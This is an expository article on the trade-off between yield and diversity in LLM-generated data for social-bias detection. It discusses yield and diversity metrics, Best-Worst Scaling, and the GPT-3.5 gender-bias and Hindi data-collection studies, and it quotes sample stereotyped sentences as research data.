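# Yield versus diversity in LLM-generated data for detecting social bias

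## Social-bias detection and the measures of yield and diversity

Social-bias detection is the automatic identification of text that treats or describes people unequally because of the group they belong to. Platforms, AI companies and researchers use it to moderate posts, audit language models' training text and check their output. A detector is a model that labels or scores text for social bias or hate speech. Building one requires thousands of biased and unbiased example sentences that people have judged for bias, and biased sentences are hard to find in ordinary writing.

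Large language models, programs that write text in response to an instruction called a prompt, can help ease the shortage. A researcher can use one to generate hundreds of biased sentences within minutes. This generated, or synthetic, text can contain bias at a high rate, but the sentences tend to repeat a few themes in simple language, and many don't reflect how bias appears in a particular society. Yield and diversity describe this trade-off. Yield is the share of examined candidates that pass a stated test, usually "is biased". Diversity is how much the collected examples differ from one another in theme, wording and structure.

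### What a detector looks for

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, tested whether detectors could identify if a text expresses bias against a demographic group, and along which of nine axes. The axes are gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, and one text can fall under several. A comment that Arabs are all rich counts as biased on race. A comment complaining that people take every black person for a criminal counts as unbiased, because the writer mentions the stereotype to reject it.

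Detectors are usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are biased, and recall (R) is the share of biased texts that the detector flags. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), so it falls sharply if either one is low. It doesn't count the unbiased texts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a model that flags too many texts can still score well. In the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B, with ten worked examples in its prompt, scored an F1 of 88.8% while flagging 56% of the unbiased texts. About 70% of the benchmark was biased, so these false alarms lowered precision only a little. Results like the team's explain the demand for labelled data, because RoBERTa-base, a far smaller and older model that they trained on labelled examples, scored 90.8%, flagged 30% of the unbiased texts and took 13 milliseconds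 per text, compared with 591 for Llama.

Social bias overlaps with hate speech and toxicity but is distinct from both. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it broadly, as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural power differences. In text, it more narrowly means a statement or implication that treats or describes people unequally because of their group. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the United Nations definition of hate speech as offensive discourse that targets people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Toxic language is rude or aggressive regardless of its target. Two gamers swearing at each other are using toxic language, for example, but it may have nothing to do with any social group. Biased text can also be polite, as in "Older employees struggle with technology",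 an example from *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025).

Much social bias sounds complimentary. In *StereoSet* (2020), a collection of stereotypes written by paid contributors, a sentiment classifier labeled 59% of the stereotypes as positive. The positive class also included neutral sentences, so the share of real compliments is lower, but "Asians are good at math" is among them. Detectors designed to find hostility miss such sentences. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 90% on a dataset of hateful posts but 36% on text from *StereoSet*. However, it scored 92% on a set of stereotypes about queer people. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) had already reported that models could classify posts as offensive more easily than they could state the biased implication, especially when the implication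 shared few words with the post.

### Why biased sentences are scarce, and where researchers get them

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, someone reading tweets at random would have to read about 345,000 to find 1,000 hateful ones. Stereotypes are probably more common than hate, though they are also easier to overlook. Searching with an existing detector is also unreliable. When Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by hate score, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive, profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group.

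Researchers therefore narrow the search before anyone reads the texts. Mining means retrieving text that people wrote from an existing source such as news, tweets or comments. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) mined Reddit this way. They picked communities where race is a regular subject, kept posts that contained a term from a list of racial words and had at least one story among the replies, and then kept only those with a sentence resembling a known stereotype. About 25,500 posts remained, and 14.1% of them expressed a racial stereotype. Such filters also lose material. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) acknowledges that word lists can miss stereotypes that name the group by an unusual label or stretch over several sentences.

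There are four common alternatives to mining:

- Templates put lists of groups and traits into fixed sentence frames. They give precise control and little linguistic variety, in the assessment of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*.
- Translation carries a labelled dataset from one language into another, along with the preoccupations of the place it came from.
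- Crowdsourcing pays people to write biased sentences. *Reinforcement Guided Multi-Task Learning Framework for Low-Resource Stereotype Detection* (2022) credits the method with good coverage of existing stereotypes but calls many of the sentences contrived and unlikely in regular discourse.
- Prompting a language model is the cheapest and easiest to scale. It may lack the unpredictability of natural text.

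Human-written data also contains repetition. The most distinctive words in *StereoSet* were traits that several contributors had attached to the same groups.

The data is then used either to train a detector to flag bias or to test how well a detector or a language model behaves. A theme missing from the training set may reduce accuracy somewhat, but if it is missing from the test set, failures on that theme go unnoticed. Near-copies that appear in both sets are also a problem, because a detector can score well on them by remembering its training data. Majumdar and colleagues guarded against this by deleting 3,657 items that closely resembled one another.

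### Yield

The formula is short:

yield = candidates that pass the test / candidates examined

Yield is the precision of a collection method. If one judgement costs c, one usable example costs c divided by the yield. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) spent about half a dollar per item on annotation for *SeeGULL*, a dataset of stereotypes from around the world. At that price, a biased sentence costs $2.50 when the yield is 20% and $0.54 when it is 92%.

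A yield figure depends on which items are counted and what total they are divided by. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024) gives a yield of 92% for sentences from GPT-3.5, counting those that readers did not mark as "non-sensical", while the figures beside it for mined text count sentences that a reader judged biased. The choice of denominator also changes the result. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues sent 155,380 prompts to each of eight models, received 791,283 usable answers and labelled 109,788 of those hateful. The yield is 13.9% per usable answer but 8.8% per prompt, because the models refused many requests. On Reddit, Gunturi and colleagues found a yield of 14.1%, which falls to 4% if the denominator is the 90,061 posts that went into their last filter.

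The studies also differ in who judges the data. Gunturi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for labelling after checking it against three people on 50 posts, where it matched the human majority 88% of the time. Jha and colleagues recruited annotators who live in the region that a stereotype concerns. Their counts depend heavily on how many annotators must agree. From the same judgments, 7,750 candidates count as stereotypes if at least one of three annotators must say so, and 1,171 if all three must.

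A stricter rule for accepting examples raises precision but misses more of the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues ran six automatic judges over 14,385 posts that people had already labelled. When three votes were enough to call a post hateful, the panel caught 95.9% of the hateful posts with a precision of 67.8%. When all six judges had to agree, precision rose to 85.2%, but the panel caught only 30.7%. The team settled on four votes, which gave the best F1. A strict rule drops the examples that judges disagree about, and these are likely to include subtle bias. Gunturi and colleagues had the same problem with their similarity filter, which let in too many off-topic posts when it was loose and excluded subtler stereotypes when it was tight. A researcher can therefore raise a method's yield while making its output less diverse.

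### Diversity and coverage

Diversity has no single formula. The simplest measure is a theme count: someone groups the sentences by the belief they express and counts the groups. This is easy to understand, but the count depends on how the sorter separates themes ("women drive badly" and "women cannot handle machines" could be one theme or two). It is also the same whether the sentences are spread evenly across the themes or nearly all belong to one.

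Counting unique words is a way to measure diversity without a sorter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) list a related measure, the type-token ratio, in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. It divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Neither measure captures meaning, so one stereotype phrased fifty ways scores well. Both also depend on text length. Among the *PersonaHate* texts, those written in the voice of general-purpose characters had 3,412 unique words per thousand samples, against 2,847 for those in the voice of characters modelled on hateful forum posts. The first group's texts were also about 18% longer at the median, which alone would account for part of the gap.

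The other common measures rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together, and the cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Mean pairwise cosine distance is the average of this over every pair in a dataset:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs

A higher D means more varied text. When Zhang and colleagues added a persona, a short description of an imagined speaker, to the prompts for one model, D rose from 0.42 to 0.58.

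However, the average distance between items can be high even when many of them are duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give an example with 16 points in a square of side 1, using straight-line distance. If four points coincide in each corner, 24 of the 120 pairs have distance 0, 64 have distance 1 and 32 have distance 1.41, for an average of 0.91. If the 16 points are spread evenly over the square, the average drops to 0.71. By this measure, four sentences copied four times each can score higher than sixteen different ones, because items at the extremes raise the average even when the middle is empty. Mironov and Prokhorenkova reviewed existing measures and found none that met all three of their modest requirements: the score should rise when distances grow, a duplicate should count for less than any new item, and small changes in distance should not make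 the score jump. They constructed two measures that meet all three, but both are too slow to compute in practice.

Fill distance works from the gaps. It takes a reference set, finds the distance from each reference item to the nearest selected item, and reports the largest:

F = the maximum over reference items r of the minimum over selected items s of d(r, s)

A lower F is better. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a separate reference corpus, adding personas reduced F from 0.81 to 0.67. Since F is the worst gap, one unusual reference text can determine its value, and a dataset may improve everywhere else without changing the score. Duplicates do not affect it. Both distances also depend on embedding similarity, and similarity to a biased sentence is poor evidence of bias. In Gunturi and colleagues' work, every Reddit post that reached the labelling stage had passed a fairly loose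 test of similarity to a stereotype, but 86% of those posts expressed no stereotype.

Fill distance leads to a different property, coverage, which is how much of the bias in a society or a reference corpus the collected examples represent. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, which does little harm when the aim is to fill an abstract space. The distinction matters for social bias, because a dataset can include hundreds of American stereotypes in varied English and contain nothing about caste.

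In *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured a gap of this sort in India. Two earlier collections, one built from dictionaries and one with a language model, together had stereotypes about 27 identity terms. The team asked students at public universities to write down stereotypes they knew, and the 655 usable responses added about 500 terms. Even for the 17 state identities in the older collections, the survey added more than 140 stereotypes to the existing 33. Because 92.5% of the respondents were between 18 and 24, the survey gives only a lower bound on what the older collections lacked.

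Coverage depends in turn on cultural relevance, which is whether a sentence makes sense and expresses a recognised bias in the society the data is meant for. That society can be a single region within a country. In the survey by Dev and colleagues, all 24 people who volunteered the stereotype that Gujaratis are business people were in western India.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an annotator reads 1,000 sentences from each of two sources. In source A, which might be mined text, 20% of the sentences are biased, and the biased sentences are spread evenly over 150 themes. In source B, which might be the output of a prompted model, 92% are biased, and these are spread evenly over 20 themes.

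If a source has K equally common themes, the chance that one biased sentence misses a given theme is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that n sentences all miss it is (1 − 1/K)^n. The expected number of distinct themes among n biased sentences is therefore K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased sentences | 200 | 920 |
| Themes in the source | 150 | 20 |
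| Expected distinct themes found | 111 | 20 |
| Cost per biased sentence, at $0.50 a reading | $2.50 | $0.54 |
| Cost per distinct theme | $4.50 | $25.00 |

For the same number of generated sentences, Source B yields nearly five times as many biased sentences as Source A but covers less than a fifth as many themes. B's first 100 biased sentences contain all or nearly all of its 20 themes, and the other 820 add almost none. Source A would reach 20 themes with about 21 biased sentences, so it could match B's theme count with a yield of only 2%. Real themes are never equally common, which would lower both sources' theme counts.

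Still, A is not clearly better. It supplies fewer than two sentences for each theme it reaches, and a detector may need to see many phrasings of a belief before it recognises a new one. B supplies 46 sentences per theme, though these add almost nothing if they are copies of one another. Relevance can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that people in the target society would recognise only 15 of A's 150 themes and 15 of B's 20. The annotator would then expect to find about 11 recognisable themes in A and all 15 in B. This arithmetic does not show when a high yield produces useful data, so experiments with real sentences are needed.

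## Generating gender-biased English sentences with GPT-3.5

In an early experiment using generated text to study gender bias in English, *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write 1,000 sentences. Twenty people compared the sentences with one another, and these comparisons were used to score each sentence from 0 (least negatively biased) to 1 (most). The team wanted to get around the scarcity of biased text and to see what biases the model would produce despite its content moderation. They chose scores over yes-or-no labels because the right remedy for a biased model may depend on how severe the bias is.

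Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives October 23, 2026 as the date of its removal from the API. Current models may not share the faults described below, which were found in a 2023 model.

### Seeds and prompts

Every sentence started from a seed, a short sentence that the model had to rework. The team collected 500 of them.

| Seed type | Number | Source | Content |
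|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 150 | *StereoSet* | A gender and a stereotype about it |
| Implicit | 150 | COPA | A gender but no stereotype |
| Neutral | 150 | COPA | No gender |
| Random | 50 | COPA | Unsorted |

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a 2011 test of commonsense reasoning about causes, made up of everyday sentences. The team's categories are sometimes imprecise. One of their examples of an implicit seed, "The climbers failed to reach the peak of the mountain", doesn't mention gender.

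Half of the explicit seeds are about men and half are about women. The people who wrote them for *StereoSet* all worked in the United States, and the distinctive words in its gender section include "bossy", "homemaker" and "breadwinner". The explicit part of the dataset therefore leaned towards American ideas about character and family roles before the model generated any sentences.

The team used two prompts. In the conversion prompt, they instructed the model to turn a statement into one that is biased against a gender. It turned the seed about climbers into a sentence about male climbers who failed because they were too competitive to work as a team. In the completion prompt, they instructed the model to keep the seed as an opening and complete the sentence in a gender-biased way. It continued "The country discovered new land" by crediting "the brave men who explored it". Both prompts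 included worked examples, which the team wrote by hand from 120 of the seeds.

A third prompt asked for a long biased conversation between two people. The team dropped it because too many of the conversations were neutral. They suspected that bias takes much more text to show in a conversation than in a single sentence.

### Faults in the early rounds

The team settled on these prompts after several rounds of reading the output and noting its faults. When a seed mentioned a man or a woman, the model often just swapped the gender or added a familiar trait. This produced blunt bias, while bias in ordinary text is more often implicit. Most sentences were about physical traits and professions, with claims such as "women can't do this" and "men are better at that". The model also copied the sentence structure of the worked examples.

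In about 40% of the early output, the model forced in bias even when the resulting sentence made little sense. One example was "The item was packaged in bubble wrap because the woman had delicate hands". Such a sentence could raise the yield, since a reader asked only whether it is biased might well say yes. But hardly anyone would write it, and a detector trained on many like it could learn to flag odd reasoning instead of stereotypes.

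To fix this, the team chose more seeds without gendered words or physical traits. They also rewrote the worked examples to remove simple attributes the model could repeat, and varied the sentence structure.

The effect of these changes is hard to judge because Hada and colleagues give no new figure for forced bias in the final sentences, and no theme count or embedding distance. They acknowledge that some faults persisted and that the themes have "limited diversity". They add that the model can draw only on its training text, so it may miss forms of bias that people have experienced, and that the worked examples reflect the researchers' own sensibilities. For comparison, they quote a mined sentence from an earlier dataset, "Among them was the president himself", where the only sign of gender is a pronoun. Hada and colleagues later used the 100 most biased generated sentences in *Akal Badi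 ya Bias*, their study in India, as queries to search Hindi text for similar sentences.

### Best-Worst Scaling

People use numbers inconsistently, so asking them to rate bias on a numerical scale can give unreliable scores. One person may give a 7 where another gives an 8, and many prefer the middle of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked workers to rate 180 words and phrases twice for how positive or negative they were. In 37% of cases, a worker's second rating of an item differed from the first.

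Best-Worst Scaling replaces the number with a choice. An annotator sees four sentences and picks the most and the least biased. The sample question that Hada and colleagues gave their annotators had these four:

- A: "She was driving carelessly and got the car dented."
- B: Burly men work hard to clear a fallen tree.
- C: The speaker resolves to get fitter, so as to fit into old dresses and look attractive again.
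- D: A schoolgirl with a cute pink backpack chats with her friends about fashion.

Suppose an annotator picks A as the most negatively biased and B as the least. A then ranks above B, C and D, and both C and D rank above B. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of C and D unknown.

A simple count turns the choices into scores. In the notation of *You are an expert annotator* (2024), adapted here to bias, the score of sentence i is:

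s(i) = (times chosen as most biased − times chosen as least biased) / times judged

If annotators judge a sentence 20 times and choose it as the most biased 12 times and the least biased twice, it scores (12 − 2) / 20 = 0.5. Raw scores range from −1 to 1, so this score becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method also saves work. A thousand sentences form 499,500 pairs, too many to compare one by one. Hada and colleagues instead used 2,000 sets of four sentences, with each sentence in eight different sets. Two or three people judged each set, giving 5,285 judgments in total and between 16 and 24 for each sentence.

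Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared Best-Worst Scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases, using the same number of annotations for each method. To measure split-half reliability, they randomly divided the annotations into two halves, computed a set of scores from each half, and correlated the two sets, repeating this 100 times. Reliability was 0.98 for Best-Worst Scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and Best-Worst Scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations. The difference was largest for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 for Best-Worst Scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. However, whole sentences are harder to compare than phrases, and Hada and colleagues later found that rural annotators in India struggled with the format.

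Best-Worst Scaling also can't measure yield by itself. Each judgment adds one "most" and one "least", so the converted scores average about 0.5 whether the sentences are all mild or all vicious. The scores only rank sentences within the dataset, so someone still has to decide the score above which a sentence counts as biased.

### Who rated the sentences

All 20 annotators worked at Microsoft Research India, and the team found them through personal referrals. Twelve were men and eight were women. All were from India, had at least an undergraduate degree and native proficiency in English, and already knew something about gender bias.

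The annotations had a split-half reliability of 0.86. This is good for such a subjective task, but it measures agreement within a small, highly educated group of colleagues. Another group might agree just as closely on a different ranking. The annotators also didn't judge whether the sentences expressed biases common in India, although many of the seeds came from American stereotypes.

Under the instructions, patronising remarks counted as negative bias, but statements that favour a gender, such as "Women are great leaders", belonged at the least biased end of the scale, below neutral ones. A stereotype that sounds like a compliment can therefore score very low. For example, "Sunlight entered the room, illuminating her delicate features" scored 0.15.

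### How seeds and prompts affected the scores

After reading through the ranked sentences, the team divided them into three bins.

| Score | Sentences | Typical content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.316 | 364 | Largely neutral | A potter forms a beautiful vase with "his skilled hands" (0.08) |
| 0.316 to 0.579 | 248 | References to gender, mostly without an explicit stereotype | The speaker asks a girlfriend to decorate a boring room (0.45) |
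| 0.579 to 1 | 388 | Explicit stereotypes and comparisons between men and women | "A male is the superior gender, unlike the weak and emotional female" (1.00) |

Both prompts always asked for a biased sentence, but more than a third of the results were largely neutral. The yield is 39% if only the top bin counts as biased and 64% if the middle bin also counts. Both figures depend on bin boundaries that the team set by hand.

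The seed strongly affected how biased the generated sentence was. Hada and colleagues report that all the sentences from explicit seeds fell in the top bin, along with a third of those from implicit seeds. The middle bin held sentences from implicit and neutral seeds, and the bottom bin held sentences from neutral and random ones. The dataset averages two sentences per seed, so roughly 300 of the 388 most biased sentences probably began as stereotypes a person wrote for *StereoSet*. In those cases the model mainly rephrased or extended a known bias. Using more explicit seeds could raise the yield, but the themes would then come largely from the seed collection and have the same gaps.

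The prompt also mattered. Most conversions fell in the top bin, while completions were spread fairly evenly over all three. A likely reason is that a conversion can change the whole sentence, while a completion has to keep its opening, which may be harmless.

Phrases such as "women are" and "that men" distinguished the most biased bin of sentences from the middle bin, where "his wife" and "she had" were more typical. Hada and colleagues conclude that people see statements about a whole gender as more biased than statements about an individual. A detector could therefore rank many of these sentences correctly just by detecting generalisations about men or women.

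### How existing detectors compared with the raters

Hada and colleagues then checked how closely automatic scores followed the human ones. They used Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

One detector was a multilingual model that the team trained on *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a corpus of 32,900 Chinese sentences labelled for gender bias. Another, HateBERT, was trained to score offensiveness using Ruddit, a set of English Reddit comments. A third, Perspective API, is a Google service that scores comments for toxicity and related qualities. The team also showed GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 eight sentences with human scores, then asked them for a score between 0 and 1.

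| System | Quality scored | r with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gender bias | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gender bias | 0.71 |
| Perspective API | Identity attack | 0.44 |
| Model trained on CORGI-PM | Gender bias | 0.41 |
| HateBERT trained on Ruddit | Offensiveness | 0.38 |
| Perspective API | Toxicity | 0.32 |
| Perspective API | Threat | 0.04 |

The Perspective figures are consistent with the distinction between social bias and toxicity. Of the six qualities Perspective scores, identity attack is the closest to bias against a group and had the highest correlation, while threat had almost none.

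The correlation of 0.41 is harder to interpret. The model labelled 82% of the Chinese test sentences correctly, but here the language and the society's stereotypes were different, and a graded scale replaced the two labels. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation, so the result is weak evidence about gender-bias detectors in general. The comparison also favours the GPT models, because only they were given examples from the dataset.

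Few researchers will be able to repeat these measurements. OpenAI set the same October shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Perspective API will end on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### What GPT-4's 0.81 shows

A model can reach a high r without scoring subtle sentences well, because a large share of the dataset is either plainly neutral or plainly sexist. When Hada and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its scores for 60 sentences, they found that its reasoning was often flawed where the bias was implicit. In one sentence, a woman delays a trip by stopping at every rest area and taking forever to get ready. Its score from the annotators' choices was 0.61, but GPT-4 gave it 0.25 and called the bias slight. GPT-4 did better on a sentence about a grandfather who tells his grandsons that boys don't cry, where the stereotype is explicit.

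Another problem is that GPT-4 belongs to the same model family as GPT-3.5, which wrote the sentences. Language models often favour text from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged pairs of answers that they had not written themselves. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar preference in rankings of medical answers. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found the effect in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

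A simple preference for GPT-3.5's writing can't explain the correlation of r = 0.81, because GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,000 sentences, and r wouldn't change if GPT-4 added the same bonus to every score. Similarity between the two models could raise r only by helping GPT-4 rank the sentences correctly.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write test texts, mostly in languages with little training data, and then translate them. Each model tended to rank higher on its own texts than on those by the other two, even when an independent program scored the translations. They traced much of this advantage to repetitive writing, and selecting more varied texts reduced it somewhat. If they are right, low diversity can make a test too easy for the model that wrote it, and perhaps for related models. The effect may be weaker in English, since they also found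 that models write more varied text in languages they handle well.

GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the sentences and was given the same kind of scored examples as GPT-4, but it reached only 0.71, which counts against family resemblance as the main explanation. GPT-4's greater ability probably accounts for much of the difference. The exact figure may also depend on the 0-to-1 scale, because *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that agreement between model scores and human labels varies with the design of the scale.

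The 0.81 therefore shows that GPT-4 could rank GPT-3.5's sentences much as 20 Microsoft employees in India did, but not how well it would find bias in human-written text. To separate GPT-4's ability from the effect of its similarity to GPT-3.5, the team would have needed human-written sentences rated in the same way, and an equally capable model from another company to score both sets.

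## Eight ways of finding gender-biased sentences for Hindi

All the sentences in *Fifty Shades of Bias* came from one model, so the dataset offers no comparison with other sources of biased text. Hada and colleagues made such a comparison in *Akal Badi ya Bias*. They wanted gender-biased sentences for Hindi, but most methods of finding such sentences had been designed for other languages, mainly English. They tried eight combinations of text and method, then read a sample of what each produced.

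| Method | Text | Language read | Test | Sentences read | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | News, magazines and blogs (IndicCorp v2) | Hindi | Biased | 200 | 20% |
| Machine translation | BUG | Hindi | Biased and relevant to India | 100 | 24% |
| Machine translation | CORGI-PM | Hindi | Biased and relevant to India | 100 | 33% |
| Classifier trained on CORGI-PM | YouTube comments | Mostly English | Biased | 100 | 36% |
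| Scorer trained on *Fifty Shades of Bias* | YouTube comments | Mostly English | Biased | 100 | 21% |
| Adjective search with mBERT | Tweets and short news sentences | Hindi | Biased | 200 | 3% |
| Adjective search with IndicBERT | Tweets and short news sentences | Hindi | Biased | 200 | 0% |
| Generation with GPT-3.5-Turbo | New sentences | English | Not "non-sensical" | 1,800 | 92% |

Only one author judged each sentence, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed. The samples are also small. With 100 sentences, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 33% for a yield of 24%, and about 25% to 43% for a yield of 33%. The gap between the two translated datasets could therefore be due to chance.

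### Searching news text for similar sentences

The embedding search used LaBSE, an embedding model that can match sentences across 109 languages. The team embedded 10 million Hindi sentences from IndicCorp v2 and retrieved the five closest to each of the 100 most biased sentences from *Fifty Shades of Bias*. Two authors read 200 of the 500 candidates and found about 40 biased ones.

Hada and colleagues had expected more from such a large collection and such blunt queries. They suggest that publishers had already removed or softened biased language. The embeddings may also be part of the cause. In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025) collected stereotypes and their opposites in Indian settings and found that standard embedding models barely separated the two. In one example, the sentences differ only in whether the family in a luxurious mansion is Brahmin, a caste stereotyped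 as well off, or Dalit, a group stereotyped as poor. If one word can reverse the stereotype but hardly change the embedding, a search will return many sentences that share the query's subject but not its bias.

The team also had 10 million Hindi tweets, which they used for the adjective search. Running LaBSE on these tweets would have helped show whether the news text or the embeddings caused the low yield.

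This method also limits diversity because it retrieves only sentences close to its 100 queries. The queries were generated English sentences, and many of them probably began as American stereotypes. A common Indian bias that resembled none of them would rarely turn up, even if the news text contained it.

### Translating biased sentences from English and Chinese

BUG contains 108,000 English sentences from Wikipedia and medical research text, selected using grammatical patterns that find a person and a matching pronoun. About 54,000 are marked as stereotypical for gender roles. One sentence in BUG describes Manu Prakash as among the most imaginative scientists of "his generation". CORGI-PM, the Chinese corpus, has about 5,200 sentences that people labelled as biased.

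Hada and colleagues took 100 biased sentences from each dataset and translated them with Microsoft's Azure Translate. One author checked whether each result was still biased and made sense in India. Every sentence was already labelled biased, so the yields of 24% and 33% mean that roughly two thirds to three quarters of the sentences failed this check after translation.

Many of the failures were ungrammatical or out of place in India. The translations were also too formal. The software translated "teacher" as *adhyapak*, although Hindi speakers commonly say "teacher". Grammar may explain some of the loss from BUG, because Hindi uses the same third-person pronouns for men and women. Hindi verbs and adjectives can still show gender, but translation may remove a stereotype that depends on "his".

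A later project suggests that the stereotypes themselves apply in India more often than these yields imply. In *BharatBBQ*, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) adapted an American test in which a model answers questions about short scenes. They dropped the material on race, then checked the other 200 scene templates against stereotypes they had confirmed in India. They kept 164 unchanged, including all 25 on gender identity, adapted 20 and removed 16. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the templates were written to express well-known stereotypes, while many BUG sentences only hint at one. Still, they suggest that the wording caused much of the loss.

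Tomar and colleagues also show how to make translation more reliable. They translated each example, translated it back into English and compared the result with the original. If the similarity fell below 0.75, a native-language annotator checked and corrected the translation. This takes more work, but even at a yield of 24%, BUG's 54,000 stereotypical sentences would provide about 13,000 usable ones in Hindi. Someone would have to read all 54,000 to find them.

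### Picking out YouTube comments

The team collected 7,340 comments on videos about Indian controversies, including the hijab ban and the parading of women in Manipur. They then used two models to pick out the biased comments.

One method used the multilingual model mBERT, trained on CORGI-PM, as a classifier, much as in the English study. It flagged 343 comments, or 4.7%. An author read a random 100 of these and judged 36 to be biased.

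The other was a scorer. The team trained IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, on the 1,000 generated sentences and their human scores. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.85 on generated sentences kept out of training. An author then read the 100 comments it scored highest and found that only 21 were biased.

The collection contained enough biased comments for the scorer to do much better. If 36% of the 343 flagged comments were biased, there were at least about 120, enough to fill the top 100. The comparison also favours the scorer, because the author read its highest-scoring picks but only a random sample of the classifier's.

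Hada and colleagues blame the change in language and the switch from edited or generated sentences to social media. They describe the scorer's training text as "rudimentary and artificial". The comments were mostly in English, often attacked individuals instead of groups, and were sometimes very profane, so a model could easily misclassify an insult as gender bias. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of generated text, since the classifier also had far more training data and a different base model. Still, the scorer's 0.85 poorly predicted its performance on real comments.

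Nobody read a sample of the comments the classifier didn't flag, so the 36% yield doesn't show how many biased comments the classifier missed or whether those expressed subtler kinds of bias.

### Searching for adjectives associated with women

For the last kind of mining, the team followed the method behind CORGI-PM. They took 684 Hindi adjectives from the internet and used embeddings to check whether each was closer to the Hindi word for "woman" or "man". They kept the adjectives that leaned most strongly towards "woman" and retrieved sentences containing them from Hindi tweets and Kathbath. Kathbath is a collection of short sentences written for speech recordings and drawn from an earlier version of IndicCorp.

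They ran this search once with mBERT's embeddings and once with IndicBERT's, reading 200 sentences each time. The mBERT search found about six biased sentences and the IndicBERT search found none. Because the sample was only 200 sentences, the true yield of the IndicBERT search could still be as high as 1.5%.

An adjective is weak evidence that a sentence is gender-biased. A word like "beautiful" may be associated with women in the embeddings, but a tweet can use it to describe a valley. Even when the sentence is about a woman, the description may not be biased. The method also searches only for words associated with women, so it will miss many stereotypes about men.

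The same approach had worked better in Chinese. People labelled 5,200 CORGI-PM sentences as biased and 22,500 as not biased, a yield of 19%. However, CORGI-PM had re-ranked the retrieved sentences and applied a cut-off before labelling. Hada and colleagues attribute the poor Hindi result partly to the embedding models, which can process Hindi but were trained on little text from many of the communities that speak it.

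### What the 92% measures

The team used the model to generate 1,800 English sentences from the seeds and prompts in *Fifty Shades of Bias*. Six authors read 300 each and marked those that were "non-sensical", especially in the Indian context. They marked about 8%, or roughly 144 sentences.

They did not label the other 92% as biased or unbiased. They explain in a footnote that the earlier dataset, from Hada and colleagues, had shown that such sentences vary in how biased they are. A sentence could therefore count towards the 92% without containing any bias. For example, one sentence in the earlier dataset, about a woman who is happy that the shirt she mended no longer has a hole, makes sense in India but scored only 0.29 for bias.

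The generated sentences are also not in Hindi, so anyone who wants Hindi training data must still translate them. The BUG and CORGI-PM results show how much bias machine translation can lose. When the team later needed Hindi versions for a field study, the machine translations failed its checks, so it had the sentences translated by hand.

The score bins of the earlier dataset allow a rough correction. This is an inference and not a figure that Hada and colleagues give. The top bin, mostly explicit stereotypes, held 388 of the 1,000 sentences, and the intermediate bin held 248. If the new sentences had the same mix, and if nonsense was equally common in every bin, the yields would be:

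explicit only = 0.92 × 388 / 1,000 = 36%

explicit and intermediate = 0.92 × (388 + 248) / 1,000 = 59%

The second figure is too high, because the intermediate bin includes some neutral sentences. The first depends on which bin the discarded nonsensical sentences belonged in. In the early rounds of the English work, much of the nonsense came from the model forcing bias into unsuitable sentences. The explicit yield would drop to 31% if all the discarded sentences had belonged in the top bin, and would be 39% if none had.

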